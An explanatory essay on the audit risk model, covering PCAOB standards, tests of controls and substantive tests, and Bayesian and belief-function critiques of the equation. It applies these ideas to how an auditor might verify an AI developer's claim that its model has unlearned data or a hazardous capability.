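# The Audit Risk Model: Control Reliance, Substantive Testing and the Auditing of Machine Unlearning

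## What a financial audit checks and what an unlearning claim says

The audit risk model is an equation that financial auditors use to plan their work. It multiplies the chance that a company's accounts contain a serious error by the chance that the company's own checks miss the error and the chance that the auditor misses it. Under this model, an auditor who has tested the company's internal checks and found that they work may examine fewer of its transactions directly. Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for changing a trained AI model so that it no longer holds specified data or knowledge. A developer that announces such a removal is making a claim about its model, much as a company that publishes its accounts is making a claim about its finances. An auditor of the developer's claim could examine how the removal was carried out, test the resulting model, or combine the two.

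### What the auditor gives an opinion on

A public company's financial statements include a balance sheet, which shows what the company owns and owes on one date; statements of income, shareholders' equity and cash flows over a period; and explanatory notes. Managers prepare the statements. Investors rely on them and have few other ways to see into the business, so they want someone independent to check the statements first. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of AI audits, dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which required directors to give investors audited statements.

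In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for audits of public companies. Under its *AS 1000*, which sets out the auditor's general duties, managers are responsible for the financial statements, and the auditor is responsible for expressing an opinion on them. In the sample report in the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the auditor gives a favourable opinion, formally called "unqualified" and informally "clean". It states that the financial statements present the company's position fairly "in all material respects", which is much weaker than a promise that every figure is right.

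Managers make several claims with each line in the financial statements. If a company reports $2 million of receivables, which is money that customers owe it, its managers are claiming that these debts exist (existence or occurrence), that none are left out (completeness), that $2 million is an appropriate value for them (valuation or allocation), that the company has the right to collect them (rights and obligations), and that the notes describe them properly (presentation and disclosure). Auditors call these claims assertions, and the PCAOB's *AS 1105* sorts them into the five categories in parentheses.

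The sorting matters because a good test of one assertion can be worthless for another. An auditor who asks the customers on the receivables list to confirm their debts may well discover a recorded debt that does not exist, but cannot discover a debt the company never recorded this way. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, uses this example to show how a procedure can fail however often the auditor repeats it. To look for missing sales, the auditor has to start somewhere else, for instance with shipping documents, and trace each shipment to the accounts.

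A misstatement is a figure or disclosure that departs from the accounting rules, whether through an arithmetic error, a misapplied rule or fraud. Auditors plan their work to find material misstatements. Under the legal test, which the PCAOB's *AS 2105* takes from the US Supreme Court, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. That wording is too general for planning tests, so the PCAOB also requires auditors to express materiality as a specified amount for the statements as a whole, set in light of the company's earnings and other relevant factors. For individual accounts, auditors use a smaller figure, the tolerable misstatement, because several errors that are each too small to matter can together be material. Some accounts need a lower threshold still, because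 investors may care about a modest error in a deal between the company and one of its own directors but not about an error of the same size in the stationery budget.

The auditor aims for reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB describes as high but not absolute, by reducing audit risk to an appropriately low level. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion when the financial statements are materially misstated.

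Some of that risk remains because auditors rarely examine everything. The PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the cost and time of examining all the data against the harm of a wrong conclusion. Auditors must examine every item if these factors don't justify accepting any uncertainty, but that is seldom the case. Auditors also use a sample to estimate the misstatement in the whole population. In the board's example, an auditor takes every twentieth item from a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000 among those 50 items. The sample is one twentieth of the population, so the projected overstatement is $60,000. If the auditor had set tolerable misstatement for the account at $50,000, the projection would exceed it.

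Examining every item is appropriate in some cases. The PCAOB's examples are populations made up of a few large items and procedures that a computer can run across every record.

### Controls, figures and the two kinds of test

Companies do some of the checking themselves through internal control, the processes they use to meet their goals for operations, reporting and legal compliance. Some of these processes are designed to make the financial statements reliable. The *Guide to Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2019), an introduction from the Center for Audit Quality, which is affiliated with the American Institute of CPAs, gives several everyday examples. A company may require staff to match delivery receipts with a vendor's invoice before anyone authorises payment. It may give one person the keys to the supply room and another the inventory records, so that stealing supplies and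 hiding the theft would take two people. A finance chief may compare each month's spending with the budget.

US law has required public companies to maintain such controls since the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added a yearly assessment of the controls by management and, for most large public companies, a separate audit of them. These requirements do not guarantee that the accounts are right because, as the Center for Audit Quality acknowledges, people make mistakes, employees collude, and managers sometimes override the controls.

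Auditors test a control differently from the figure it protects. A test of controls checks whether a control is well designed and whether staff applied it as prescribed. A substantive test checks the reported figures directly, regardless of how well the controls worked.

Suppose a supplier bills a company $4,800 for 40 chairs at $120 each. Before the company pays, its rules require a clerk to compare the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and initial it to approve it. The auditor first checks the invoice for the initials. This is a test of controls, and it gives evidence about whether the clerk followed the rule. The auditor then does a substantive test of the amount. The figure passes if the order and the delivery record both show 40 chairs at $120 and the accounts show $4,800.

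The two checks can give different results. If the initials are missing but the amount is right, the control failed but the accounts are still correct. The PCAOB makes the same point about payments that lack evidence of approval, and it expects misstatements caused by control deviations to be less frequent than the deviations themselves. The opposite case is more worrying, because an auditor who checked only the initials would miss a misstatement. The initials are there, but the accounts wrongly show $8,400 because the clerk signed without looking or somebody swapped two digits after the approval.

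A clerk's initials on an invoice are weak evidence even that the clerk carried out the control. In a worked example from the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, since replaced, the auditor picks 25 payments and looks for the clerk's initials on each invoice. The auditor decides that the initials are not enough, because a person may sign after a cursory glance or no review at all, and repeats the clerk's work by matching each invoice to the order and the receiving record and checking its arithmetic.

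This test of the control looks much like a test of the figure, but the two have different purposes. The auditor repeats the match to find out whether the clerk's check works, and compares the recorded amount with the documents to find out whether the accounts are right. The PCAOB's *AS 2301* permits a single "dual-purpose" test on a transaction if the auditor designs it to meet both objectives and draws a conclusion about each.

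The same standard limits how far one kind of evidence can replace the other. An auditor who wants to rely on a control to reduce substantive testing must first obtain evidence that the control was well designed and worked throughout the period of reliance. Finding no errors in the figures does not provide that evidence, because figures can be right by luck or because careful staff get them right despite a useless procedure. However good the controls are, the auditor must still perform some substantive procedures on every relevant assertion for each significant account.

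The PCAOB warns that when a company initiates, records and processes much of its information only electronically, an auditor may be unable to design substantive tests that are sufficient on their own. The auditor then has to test controls, even if this saves no work.

### What a developer may claim to have removed

The AI models discussed here consist of parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful outputs. Deleting a document from the developer's storage does not change a model that has already trained on it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, gives the example of a facial recognition system whose user invokes the "right to be forgotten" under European data protection law. Erasing the stored photographs satisfies the older idea of deletion. Unlearning also tries to remove the photographs' influence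 from the model, while preserving its performance on everything else as much as possible.

For this kind of claim there is an exact definition of success. Let $D$ be the training data, $D_f$ the part to forget, and $A$ the training procedure, which involves some randomness and therefore produces a range of possible models. Unlearning is exact if the altered model $w'$ follows the same distribution as models trained from scratch on the remaining data:

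$$w' \sim A(D \setminus D_f).$$

The simplest way to unlearn records exactly is to retrain the model without them, but this takes a great deal of computation. One design reduces the computation by splitting the data into separate portions, training a sub-model on each and combining the sub-models. A deletion request then requires retraining only the sub-model trained on that record. In approximate unlearning, the developer aims only for a model close to the retrained one, either in its parameters or in how it behaves on inputs related to the forgotten data.

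A developer may instead claim to have removed a hazardous capability, such as the ability to give usable help with making a pathogen. This claim is about what the model can do, and it does not follow from the first kind. Suppose a developer retrains a model from scratch without three virology manuals. The unlearning of those manuals is exact by the definition above, but the model may be as dangerous as before if journal articles and lecture notes in the remaining data cover the same techniques. The first kind of claim does not follow from a capability claim either. A model could lose all practical ability in virology while one of the manuals still left a measurable trace in its parameters, which might matter to a copyright holder even if it did not matter to a biosecurity official. An auditor therefore has to know which claim the developer is making before choosing a test, just as an auditor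 of receivables has to know whether the assertion is existence or completeness.

Both claims face the same difficulty because a model can stop giving an answer while its parameters still hold what is needed to produce it. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse a few thousand questions about a toxin. The training counts as successful once the model refuses them, even if the underlying knowledge remains. Because a model's output depends on the input as well as the parameters, a differently worded question may still draw out that knowledge, as may a little more training. Unlearning that matches only behaviour is open to this doubt by definition, since, as Xue and colleagues describe it, the altered model has to resemble a retrained one on specific inputs even if the parameters differ. Refusals on the tested questions would appear whether the knowledge had been removed or merely suppressed.

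Researchers have not agreed on how to tell the two apart. Xue and colleagues divide the existing checks into behavioural ones, which examine a model's responses to inputs, and parametric ones, which examine its parameters or quantities derived from them. They find no standardised framework for either, and they cite work by Jeon and colleagues in which a model passed one criterion for unlearning and failed another. They also warn that a provider could present only the favourable results.

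### How far process evidence can go

The accountant's two kinds of test have rough counterparts in unlearning. A developer might keep a list of the material to remove, log each step of the removal, run its own checks and require a sign-off before release. Each of these is an unlearning control, a step meant to prevent or catch a failed removal. An auditor can check whether these controls were sensible and whether staff followed them. The auditor can also run an outcome test, the counterpart of a substantive test, by trying to draw out of the released model the knowledge that the developer says is gone. The sign-off sheet has the same weakness as the clerk's initials, because it can be complete and genuine while the model still holds the material.

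The question is how far evidence about the developer's process can replace tests of the released model. Outcome tests alone leave a gap, because no ledger lists every question a person could ask a model. Relying on process evidence alone risks repeating the mistake of passing the $8,400 invoice. In 2023, Mökander found a similar division across AI auditing between technology-oriented audits, which assess a system's outputs for different inputs, and process-oriented audits, which assess the provider's quality management. He argued that effective auditing needs elements of both, and complained that researchers in the two areas seldom discuss each other's work.

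The audit risk model offers a way to connect them, since it was built to decide how much of one kind of evidence can make up for less of the other. No audit standard or published scheme appears to apply it to unlearning yet. Doing so is a proposal based on audit standards and unlearning research, and an auditor could not cite it as established practice. Mökander himself considers the comparison between financial and AI audits useful only up to a point, because an analogy can carry unexamined assumptions from one field into another. One such assumption is that there are records to check against. The auditor of the chairs could compare the accounts with a purchase order and a delivery record, but for a hazardous capability no equivalent document shows what the model should contain.

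## The audit risk equation and what its multiplication means

The audit risk equation multiplies separate risks to give the total, but auditors mostly work through it backwards. They decide how much overall risk they can accept, estimate the risks that come with the company, and work out how thorough their own tests need to be.

### Four risks in a chain

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines the risks for one assertion at a time, for example the claim that the recorded receivables exist. Inherent risk (IR) is how susceptible the assertion is to a material misstatement before the auditor considers any controls. Control risk (CR) is the risk that the company's controls will neither prevent such a misstatement nor detect it in time. Both arise from the company, so the auditor can assess but not reduce them. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will not detect a misstatement that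 exists, and the auditor can reduce it with more or better substantive work. *AS 1101* describes audit risk as "a function of" these risks but gives no formula.

The formula is in an appendix to the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*. It splits detection risk into two parts, because auditors usually look at an account in more than one way. Analytical procedures compare the recorded figure with what the auditor would expect from, say, last year's accounts, the budget or the rest of the industry. A test of details examines individual items, usually a sample of them. In the appendix, AP is the risk that the analytical procedures and any other relevant substantive tests miss a misstatement as large as the tolerable misstatement. TD is the risk that the sample of detailed tests leads the auditor to accept an account that contains one. Audit risk (AR) for the account is then

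$$AR = IR \times CR \times AP \times TD.$$

The multiplication comes from the chain rule of probability, which gives the chance that several events all happen. Let $E$ be the event that a material misstatement arises in the account, $C$ the event that the controls miss it, $A$ the event that the analytical procedures miss it, and $T$ the event that the detailed tests miss it. Then

$$P(E \cap C \cap A \cap T) = P(E)\,P(C \mid E)\,P(A \mid E, C)\,P(T \mid E, C, A),$$

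where the vertical bar means "given that". The four factors on the right are IR, CR, AP and TD. The chain rule does not need the events to be independent. It does need each factor to describe only the errors that got past every earlier step, and the PCAOB defines the terms in that way. TD, for instance, is the risk of incorrect acceptance given that misstatements occur and that neither the controls nor the analytical procedures detect them.

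Suppose material errors arise in half of 1,000 similar accounts, or 500. The controls miss half of those errors (250), the analytical procedures miss half of the remainder (125), and the detailed tests of a sample miss 40% of what is left (50). Audit risk is therefore 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The detailed tests can miss 40% of the errors and still keep audit risk this low because only 125 misstated accounts remain by that stage.

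An auditor planning the work usually starts with the 5% and solves for the one factor still open:

$$TD = \frac{AR}{IR \times CR \times AP}.$$

The excerpt below comes from the appendix's table of results for an audit risk of 5% and an inherent risk of 1.0, the maximum. The PCAOB cuts off the decimals, so 16% stands for 16.7%.

| Control risk | TD if AP is 30% | TD if AP is 50% | TD if AP is 100% |
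|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | test may be unnecessary | test may be unnecessary | 50% |
| 30% | 55% | 33% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 100% | 16% | 10% | 5% |

The right-hand column describes an auditor who has no other substantive evidence. If this auditor sets control risk at the maximum, the sample may carry only a 5% risk of incorrect acceptance. If tests of the controls justify a control risk of 30%, the sample may carry a risk of almost 17%, so it can be smaller. In two of the cells, the other evidence has already reduced audit risk to 5% or less, so the auditor may not need the detailed test. Skipping it is compatible with the rule that every relevant assertion in a significant account needs some substantive work, because analytical procedures are substantive. The table has no row for a control risk of zero because the PCAOB assumes that no control can be completely effective against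 errors of this size.

Control risk is different from the sampling risk in a test of controls, which is the chance that an unrepresentative sample makes a control look better than it is. *Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), gives an example. An auditor tests three controls over one account and accepts a 10% sampling risk in each test of relying on the control too much. After seeing the results, the auditor decides that the controls together deserve moderate reliance and sets control risk at 40%, which is the assessed chance that they would let a material error through.

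The PCAOB warns that the equation is "not intended to be a mathematical formula including all factors" that may influence the individual risks. It says some auditors find the equation useful in planning. The appendix also assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible, so the calculation leaves out the risk that an auditor picks an unsuitable test or fails to notice a wrong figure they examine.

According to the AICPA's guide, the result is only a general indication and is best used to compare audit plans. In its example, an audit of receivables has a control risk of 30% and an analytical procedures risk of 80%, which allows a TD of 21%. A further analytical procedure would lower the analytical procedures risk to 60% and raise the allowable TD to nearly 28%. The auditor can then decide whether the smaller sample is worth the extra procedure.

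### How the formula reached the standards

Auditors were doing less testing where controls were good before they had a formula for doing so. According to the AICPA's guide, many early audits covered every transaction, and auditors turned to selected tests around 1900 because American companies had grown so quickly. For some decades the size of these tests did not depend on the quality of a company's controls. Textbooks of the 1910s and 1920s mentioned testing less where the "internal check" was good, but few practitioners accepted the idea until the 1930s. In 1955 the institute published the audit programmes that several accountants had drawn up for the same case. The study acknowledged some link between controls and the extent of testing, but the AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (1982), a draft of the later guide, quotes its finding that "no clear-cut pattern resulted" on how much to sample.

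*The Development and Evaluation of Risk-Based Audit Approaches* (Prinsloo, 2008) traces the formula to a statistical sampling method by Elliott and Rogers. An early version appeared in the AICPA's Statement on Auditing Procedure 54 of 1972. In 1981, Statement on Auditing Standards (SAS) 39 printed an equation with three factors, for controls, analytical review and tests of details. It left out inherent risk, in effect setting it at 1, because measuring it would be difficult and potentially costly. Two years later, SAS 47 made inherent risk a separate factor. The four-factor version in the PCAOB's *AS 2315* descends from these documents, and the standard still carries an effective date of June 1983.

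### Judging inherent risk

Under PCAOB rules, the auditor assesses inherent risk from the characteristics of the account and what the early stages of the audit reveal about the company. *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk* (Leslie, 1984) compares a financial institution that holds billions of dollars' worth of marketable securities with a manufacturer of concrete expressway supports, each weighing at least two tons. If the institution left its securities on tables in an open office, they would disappear quickly, so the inherent risk that recorded securities do not exist is high. The concrete supports are unlikely to be stolen, so the manufacturer would waste money if it hired armed guards.

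The ranking can reverse for valuation. Independent services publish the market prices of the securities. Valuing the supports requires converting measurements of steel rod into kilograms, applying a price in German marks, translating the result into dollars, and adding freight and duty. The same inventory can therefore have low inherent risk for one assertion and high inherent risk for another, and an auditor who gave each company a single rating would test the wrong assertions.

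Fukukawa and Mock point out in *Auditors' Evidence Evaluation and Aggregation Using Beliefs and Probabilities* that the standards let auditors express the risks either as percentages or as grades such as low, medium and high. Prinsloo reports that practitioners prefer grades because the risks are complex, interdependent and difficult to assess. Under SAS 47, auditors were to set inherent risk at the maximum if assessing it would take more effort than it could save in testing.

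An auditor who uses grades doesn't have to defend the difference between 37% and 40%, but somebody still has to translate the grades into sample sizes. The AICPA's guide offers bands for control risk: 10% to 30% where the controls warrant substantial reliance, 20% to 70% for moderate reliance, and 60% to 100% for limited reliance or none. The bands are wide and overlap. With audit risk at 5%, inherent risk at the maximum and no other substantive tests, the "moderate" band allows a TD of 25% at one end and 7% at the other, so two auditors who agree on the grade could plan very different samples.

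Research has not settled whether grades or numbers work better. In the studies that Fukukawa and Mock review, Reimers and colleagues found that auditors agreed more about control risk when they used grades and gave lower assessments when they used numbers. Stone and Dilla found more agreement about inherent risk with numbers. An auditor could use grades for the discussion and write down the percentages used to plan the sample, so that a reviewer can see what "moderate" meant.

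### The risk that remains after a pass

The product of the four risks is the chance that a material error exists and everyone misses it. An investor holding a clean opinion has reason to care instead about the chance that the accounts are wrong given that the auditor accepted them. Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, considers this conditional probability the more appropriate measure and relates it to the product through Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

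Suppose that half of 1,000 accounts still contain a material error after the company's controls have done their work, so that $IR \times CR = 0.5$. The auditor relies on detailed tests alone and TD is 10%. The auditor misses 50 of the 500 errors, and audit risk is 5%. If sound accounts always pass, the auditor accepts the 500 sound accounts along with those 50, and 50 out of 550 is about 9%. In symbols,

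$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{IR \times CR \times TD}{IR \times CR \times TD + (1 - IR \times CR)} = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.5} \approx 0.09.$$

The gap between the two figures depends on how common errors are. If only 100 of the 1,000 accounts contained an error and the auditor missed half of them, audit risk would again be 5%, and 50 of the 950 accepted accounts (5.3%) would be wrong. If 900 contained an error and the auditor missed 50, audit risk would still be 5%, but a third of the 150 accepted accounts would be wrong. All three audits meet the same target, but an investor should trust their clean opinions to very different degrees.

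Leslie, who worked at the accounting firm Clarkson Gordon, made this objection to the American equation in 1984. He thought that SAS 47 gave too much credit where errors were unlikely and "dangerously ignores" the cases where they were likely. He preferred a formula that a Canadian study group had adopted:

$$\text{posterior risk} = \frac{IR \times CR \times AP \times TD}{IR \times CR \times AP \times TD + (1 - IR)}.$$

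The denominator leaves out the accounts in which the company's controls caught an error. Leslie's posterior risk is therefore the chance of a material error given that neither the auditor nor the company's staff has found one, and he notes that the auditor would have to ask the staff what they had found. Kinney (1984), in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, suggests a more complete treatment in which an account with a caught error goes on to the auditor like any sound account. The two treatments differ more than the exchange between Leslie and Kinney suggests.

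The table below uses Leslie's values for the other risks: CR 30%, AP 40% and TD 25%. Kinney calculates the result for an inherent risk of 25%, and the other entries in the last column come from applying the same step to Leslie's other cases.

| Inherent risk | Product of the four risks | Leslie's posterior risk | Risk if corrected accounts count as sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
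| 50% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 2.3% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 21% | 3.6% |
| 100% | 3.0% | 100% | 4.1% |

Which of the last two columns applies depends on what the auditor knows. If errors are likely and the controls usually catch them, an auditor would expect the staff to have found some. If the staff have found none, either the account was sound from the start or it contains an error that both the controls and the audit missed, and Leslie's figures apply. An auditor who knows only that the account passed the audit should use the last column, where the simple product is slightly too low but far less misleading than Leslie feared. His warning still fully applies where the controls do little, because hardly any accounts are then sound as a result of errors being corrected.

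Kinney further adjusted Leslie's formula, which assumes that sound accounts always pass. In practice, an analytical procedure or an unlucky sample sometimes makes a sound account look wrong. If analytical procedures do this 5% of the time and samples 10% of the time, fewer sound accounts pass, and Leslie's result for an inherent risk of 25% rises from 1.0% to 1.2%.

He also doubted that auditors would use the equation where Leslie thought it most dangerous. An auditor who strongly expects a material error would probably not run a test to accept or reject the account. It would make more sense to estimate the size of the error so that the company can adjust the figure, or to have the company correct its records before the audit continues. This is a fair answer if the auditor knows that errors are likely, but it helps less if the auditor has judged inherent risk too low.

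Both formulas also treat an account as either free of error or wrong by exactly a material amount. Leslie tested this simplification with a sample of 115 items, treating a 3% error rate as material. If 3% of the items in the population are wrong, a sample of this size has about a 3% chance of containing no errors. Suppose an auditor initially considers a perfect population and one with exactly 3% errors equally likely. If the sample then contains no errors, the posterior risk is 2.9%.

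If the even odds are instead between a rate just below 3% and one just above it, a clean sample leaves the risk at almost 50%, because a sample of 115 is too small to distinguish the two rates. Leslie called this case unrealistic. He said the same of a milder case, in which he spread the lower half of the odds evenly between zero and 3% and got a risk of 8.3%. He preferred to assign odds across a full range of possible error rates, which the auditor revises as evidence comes in. Kinney was not convinced that this refinement would change sample sizes much. Follow-up studies of his own 1975 model had found no meaningful difference, and he thought the imprecision of auditors' judgements might outweigh any gain.

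Eight years later, Woodhead's *Audit Risk Modelling* (1992) still described two main approaches, the multiplicative planning model in the United States and Britain and the Bayesian posterior model in Canada, and tried to bring them into one framework. The Bayesian line continues in *Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence*, by Derks, de Swart and colleagues, which uses the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis to its probability under another. In the example with 1,000 accounts, a sound account always passes and a misstated one passes 10% of the time, so a pass has a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of the account being sound. Even odds before the test become 10 to 1 after a pass, which is the same 9% chance of error. The Bayes factor is useful because it separates what the test contributed from what the auditor believed beforehand.

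### When the controls and the auditor miss the same errors

The chain rule allows the four events to depend on one another, as long as the auditor estimates each risk for the errors that remain at that stage. This is difficult because an auditor may know roughly how often a test catches material errors in general, but seldom knows how often it catches the ones that a particular company's controls let through. The appendix is confusing on this point, since the PCAOB defines AP and TD as conditional but a page later calls the four "independent risks".

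Suppose inherent risk is at the maximum, control risk is 30% and the auditor does no other substantive work. For an audit risk of 5%, the equation gives an allowable TD of about 17%, so the auditor chooses a test that misses 17% of material errors overall. Of every 1,000 such errors, the controls miss 300. The test misses 150 of these, but would have missed only 20 of the 700 that the controls caught. Its overall miss rate is 170 in 1,000, as planned, but audit risk is 15%, three times the target, because the test is strong only on errors that the controls had already caught.

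This can easily happen when the auditor and the company rely on the same evidence. Suppose a supplier bills for 40 chairs and delivers 35, and an accomplice in the storeroom signs for 40. The clerk matches the invoice to the delivery record and approves it. The auditor matches the same two documents and accepts the figure. Repeating the match on more invoices would not help, whereas counting the chairs would. (An AI auditor who probes a model with the developer's own list of questions could end up in the same position.)

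Dependence can also make audit risk lower than the product of the separately estimated risks. If a company's controls are weak mainly for a few very large transactions, and the auditor examines every large transaction individually, the auditor will catch a larger share of the errors that the controls miss than of errors in general. Whether multiplication overstates or understates audit risk depends on the particular controls and tests, so an auditor cannot correct for dependence by adding a standard margin.

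Inherent risk and control risk are also hard to separate. In a 1983 critique that Leslie quotes, Cushing and Loebbecke proposed defining inherent risk as conditional on the quality of the control system. Leslie objected that auditors would then call inherent risk high wherever controls were weak. The manufacturer with two-ton supports in an unfenced yard has weak controls but very little theft, and under this definition its auditor would do a lot of unnecessary testing.

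His own solution divided the controls into two kinds. Preventive controls, such as a vault, stop errors from arising, so he combined them with inherent risk into a single prior probability of error. He kept a separate factor only for detective controls, which catch errors after they arise. An auditor following this method gives no credit for guards around the concrete supports, because guards could hardly lower a risk that is already so small.

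Kinney favoured judging all of this together. He compared the auditor to a worker at an airport gun check, who might reasonably estimate how likely it is that a departing plane has a gun on board. The worker could not say how many passengers would carry guns if there were no checks, having never seen the airport without them. The X-ray machine both finds guns and discourages people from bringing them, so it does not fit neatly under prevention or detection. Because the check affects how passengers behave, the separate estimates may not multiply correctly even if the worker could produce them. SAS 47 allowed auditors to make one joint assessment of this kind, which avoids a multiplication that nobody can verify. However, a reviewer can then no longer see how much of the low rating came from the controls and how much from the nature of the account.

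Kinney was worried about double counting too. He believed that many auditors using the three-factor equation had already allowed for low inherent risk when they chose a figure for the controls. If an auditor who set that figure at 30%, with both inherent risk and the controls in mind, now multiplies it by an inherent risk of 50%, the combined figure drops to 15% and the allowable TD rises from about 17% to 33%. Audit risk doubles from 5% to 10%, although nothing about the company has changed.

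Prinsloo's summary lists the lack of independence among the main criticisms of the model, and she reports the conclusion that auditors should use it only for planning. Leslie had already rejected that defence, arguing that the plan and the evaluation of the evidence should rest on the same model, because otherwise the auditor assumes at the end that the plan achieved its aim. Kinney accepted that the formula needed work but defended its effect on practice, on the grounds that it identifies the factors that matter and the direction in which each should move the amount of testing. He also knew of no evidence that auditors who avoided the formula took larger samples, and he had heard one firm complain that the formula made samples too large.

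This defence supports the equation as a guide to direction, which is how the standards present it, but gives less support to the 5% as a measurement. An auditor would need evidence about the errors that get past the controls to support that figure, for example from a test that uses different records from those the company's staff use.

### Reading maximum risk as a lack of evidence

Inherent risk is 1.0 throughout the table in *AS 2315*. Read as a probability, this means that a material error is certain to arise in every account. Auditors who choose the maximum do not believe this. They usually mean that they have not looked for reasons to choose a lower figure, or that looking would cost too much. Fukukawa and Mock see a problem in expressing this lack of knowledge as certainty.

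Belief functions, a way of representing uncertainty that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence of a misstatement. The auditor can leave part of the 100% uncommitted rather than dividing all of it between "misstated" and "sound". The plausibility of a misstatement is the belief in it plus the uncommitted part. With no evidence, belief in a misstatement is zero and everything is uncommitted, so its plausibility is 100%. "Maximum risk" then means that the auditor has no evidence yet against a misstatement.

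Srivastava and Mock report in *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence* that earlier work by Srivastava and Shafer showed that the AICPA's equation makes sense as a model of plausibility. Suppose tests of the controls give 70% support to the account being sound and leave 30% uncommitted, while an independent sample gives 83% support and leaves 17% uncommitted. When all the evidence is favourable, as here, the uncommitted parts are multiplied, and $0.30 \times 0.17$ is about 5%. This is the same product as before, but it now measures how much room the evidence leaves for an error, and starting the product from 1.0 no longer implies that there is an error.

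Auditors can reasonably assume favourable evidence when planning, but they also find evidence against the accounts. Srivastava and Mock extend the formula to such mixed evidence. Suppose the sample in the example gives 60% support to the account being sound and 20% to its being misstated, with 20% uncommitted. Multiplying the plausibilities of error from the two sources gives $0.3 \times 0.4$, or 12%. Their formula also adjusts for the conflict between the favourable control tests and the unfavourable part of the sample, which raises the result to about 14%. Half of that is positive belief in a misstatement and half is uncommitted. This split helps an auditor decide what to do next, since more evidence might remove uncommitted belief, whereas a sign of actual error calls for an investigation.

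They also criticise the AICPA's equation for stopping at the individual assertion. An opinion covers the financial statements as a whole, which are right only if every account is right. If ten accounts each carried an independent 5% risk of an undetected material error, the chance of at least one such error would be about 40%. Actual risks may be lower than the planned 5%, particularly where auditors set inherent risk at the maximum out of caution. But the equation gives no method for combining the risks for individual accounts into a risk for the statements as a whole, so auditors have to rely on professional judgement. Srivastava and Mock combine the evidence level by level, from classes of transactions up to the balance sheet.

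Belief functions do not remove the problem of shared evidence. If the sample and the controls depend on the same forged delivery record, multiplying their uncommitted parts counts that record twice. It is also unclear whether auditors reason better with belief functions. Fukukawa and Mock gave 48 auditors from large Japanese firms a case about a toolmaker's receivables and randomly assigned them to express their judgements as beliefs or probabilities. The auditors assessed three assertions, received new evidence on each, and then judged whether the receivables as a whole were fairly stated.

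The form of expression did not significantly affect how strong the auditors thought the evidence was. For one of the three assertions, more of the auditors working with probabilities read supporting evidence as neutral or unfavourable, but the difference was only marginally significant. The overall judgement did not follow from the three separate ones in either group under the rule that all three assertions must be true together. Earlier studies that the paper cites had found a similar mismatch with the original equation. The TD that auditors chose as acceptable by intuition differed significantly from the one the formula gave for their own risk assessments.

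## How auditors test controls before relying on them

An auditor who puts a control risk of 30% into the audit risk equation needs evidence for that figure. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, control risk for an assertion stays at the maximum if the necessary controls are missing or ineffective, or if the auditor has too little evidence that they work. The auditor may also choose to leave it there, for example if testing the controls would take longer than the substantive work it could save. To set it lower, the auditor first selects the controls that matter to the assertion, then tests their design and whether they worked throughout the relevant period. The more the auditor plans to rely on a control, the more persuasive this evidence has to be.

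### Choosing controls and testing their design

The auditor starts from the assertion and asks how it could be wrong. A company might record a bill for chairs that never arrived. A clerk who matches invoices to delivery records could catch this, and so could a finance chief who compares spending with the budget. In *AS 2201*, which covers audits of the controls themselves, the PCAOB tells auditors to test the controls that are important to their conclusion. If the clerk's check deals with the risk well enough, the auditor usually doesn't need to test the budget comparison.

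Auditors often find the important controls through a walkthrough. They follow one transaction from its origin to the financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff, and ask people at each important step what the rules require of them. A clerk might mention that urgent orders skip the match, which the auditor would not learn from the written procedure.

A control is effectively designed if it would prevent or catch material errors when competent, authorised people carried it out as prescribed. If a company tells its clerk to compare each invoice with the purchase order but not with the delivery record, even a diligent clerk will approve a bill for 40 chairs when 40 were ordered but only 35 arrived. Checking more invoices for the clerk's initials cannot fix this, so auditors test operation only for controls that are suitably designed. An AI developer's removal checks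 can have the same kind of fault. Auditors can ordinarily judge design from a walkthrough that combines questions, observation and a look at the documents.

A small company may have too few employees to divide duties in the usual way, so its auditor has to judge whether other controls, such as an owner's review of every payment, achieve the same purpose.

### Evidence that a control operated

A control operates effectively if it works as designed and the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so. The PCAOB ranks four ways to test this, from the one that produces the least evidence to the one that produces the most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance. For the invoice match, the auditor could ask the clerk about it, watch the clerk do it, look for initials on past invoices, or repeat the match independently.

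Inquiry alone is never enough to test a control. Observation adds evidence, but the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, points out that this evidence covers only the moment when the observation takes place. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017)* (2022) therefore suggests that inquiry with inspection or re-performance may give more assurance than inquiry with observation. A clerk may also be more careful when an auditor is watching. Documents can cover the whole year, although a reviewer who initialed a page may only have glanced at it.

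Re-performance is the strongest of the four, but it can't show whether the clerk checked carefully if every invoice in the sample is correct. The auditor's result will match the clerk's approval each time, even if the clerk signed everything without checking. Invoices that the clerk sent back to suppliers would help, because they are evidence of the control catching errors.

Some controls leave no documents to inspect, so the auditor has to combine inquiry with observation or other procedures. For example, a company's records may not show its managers' attitude to accurate reporting.

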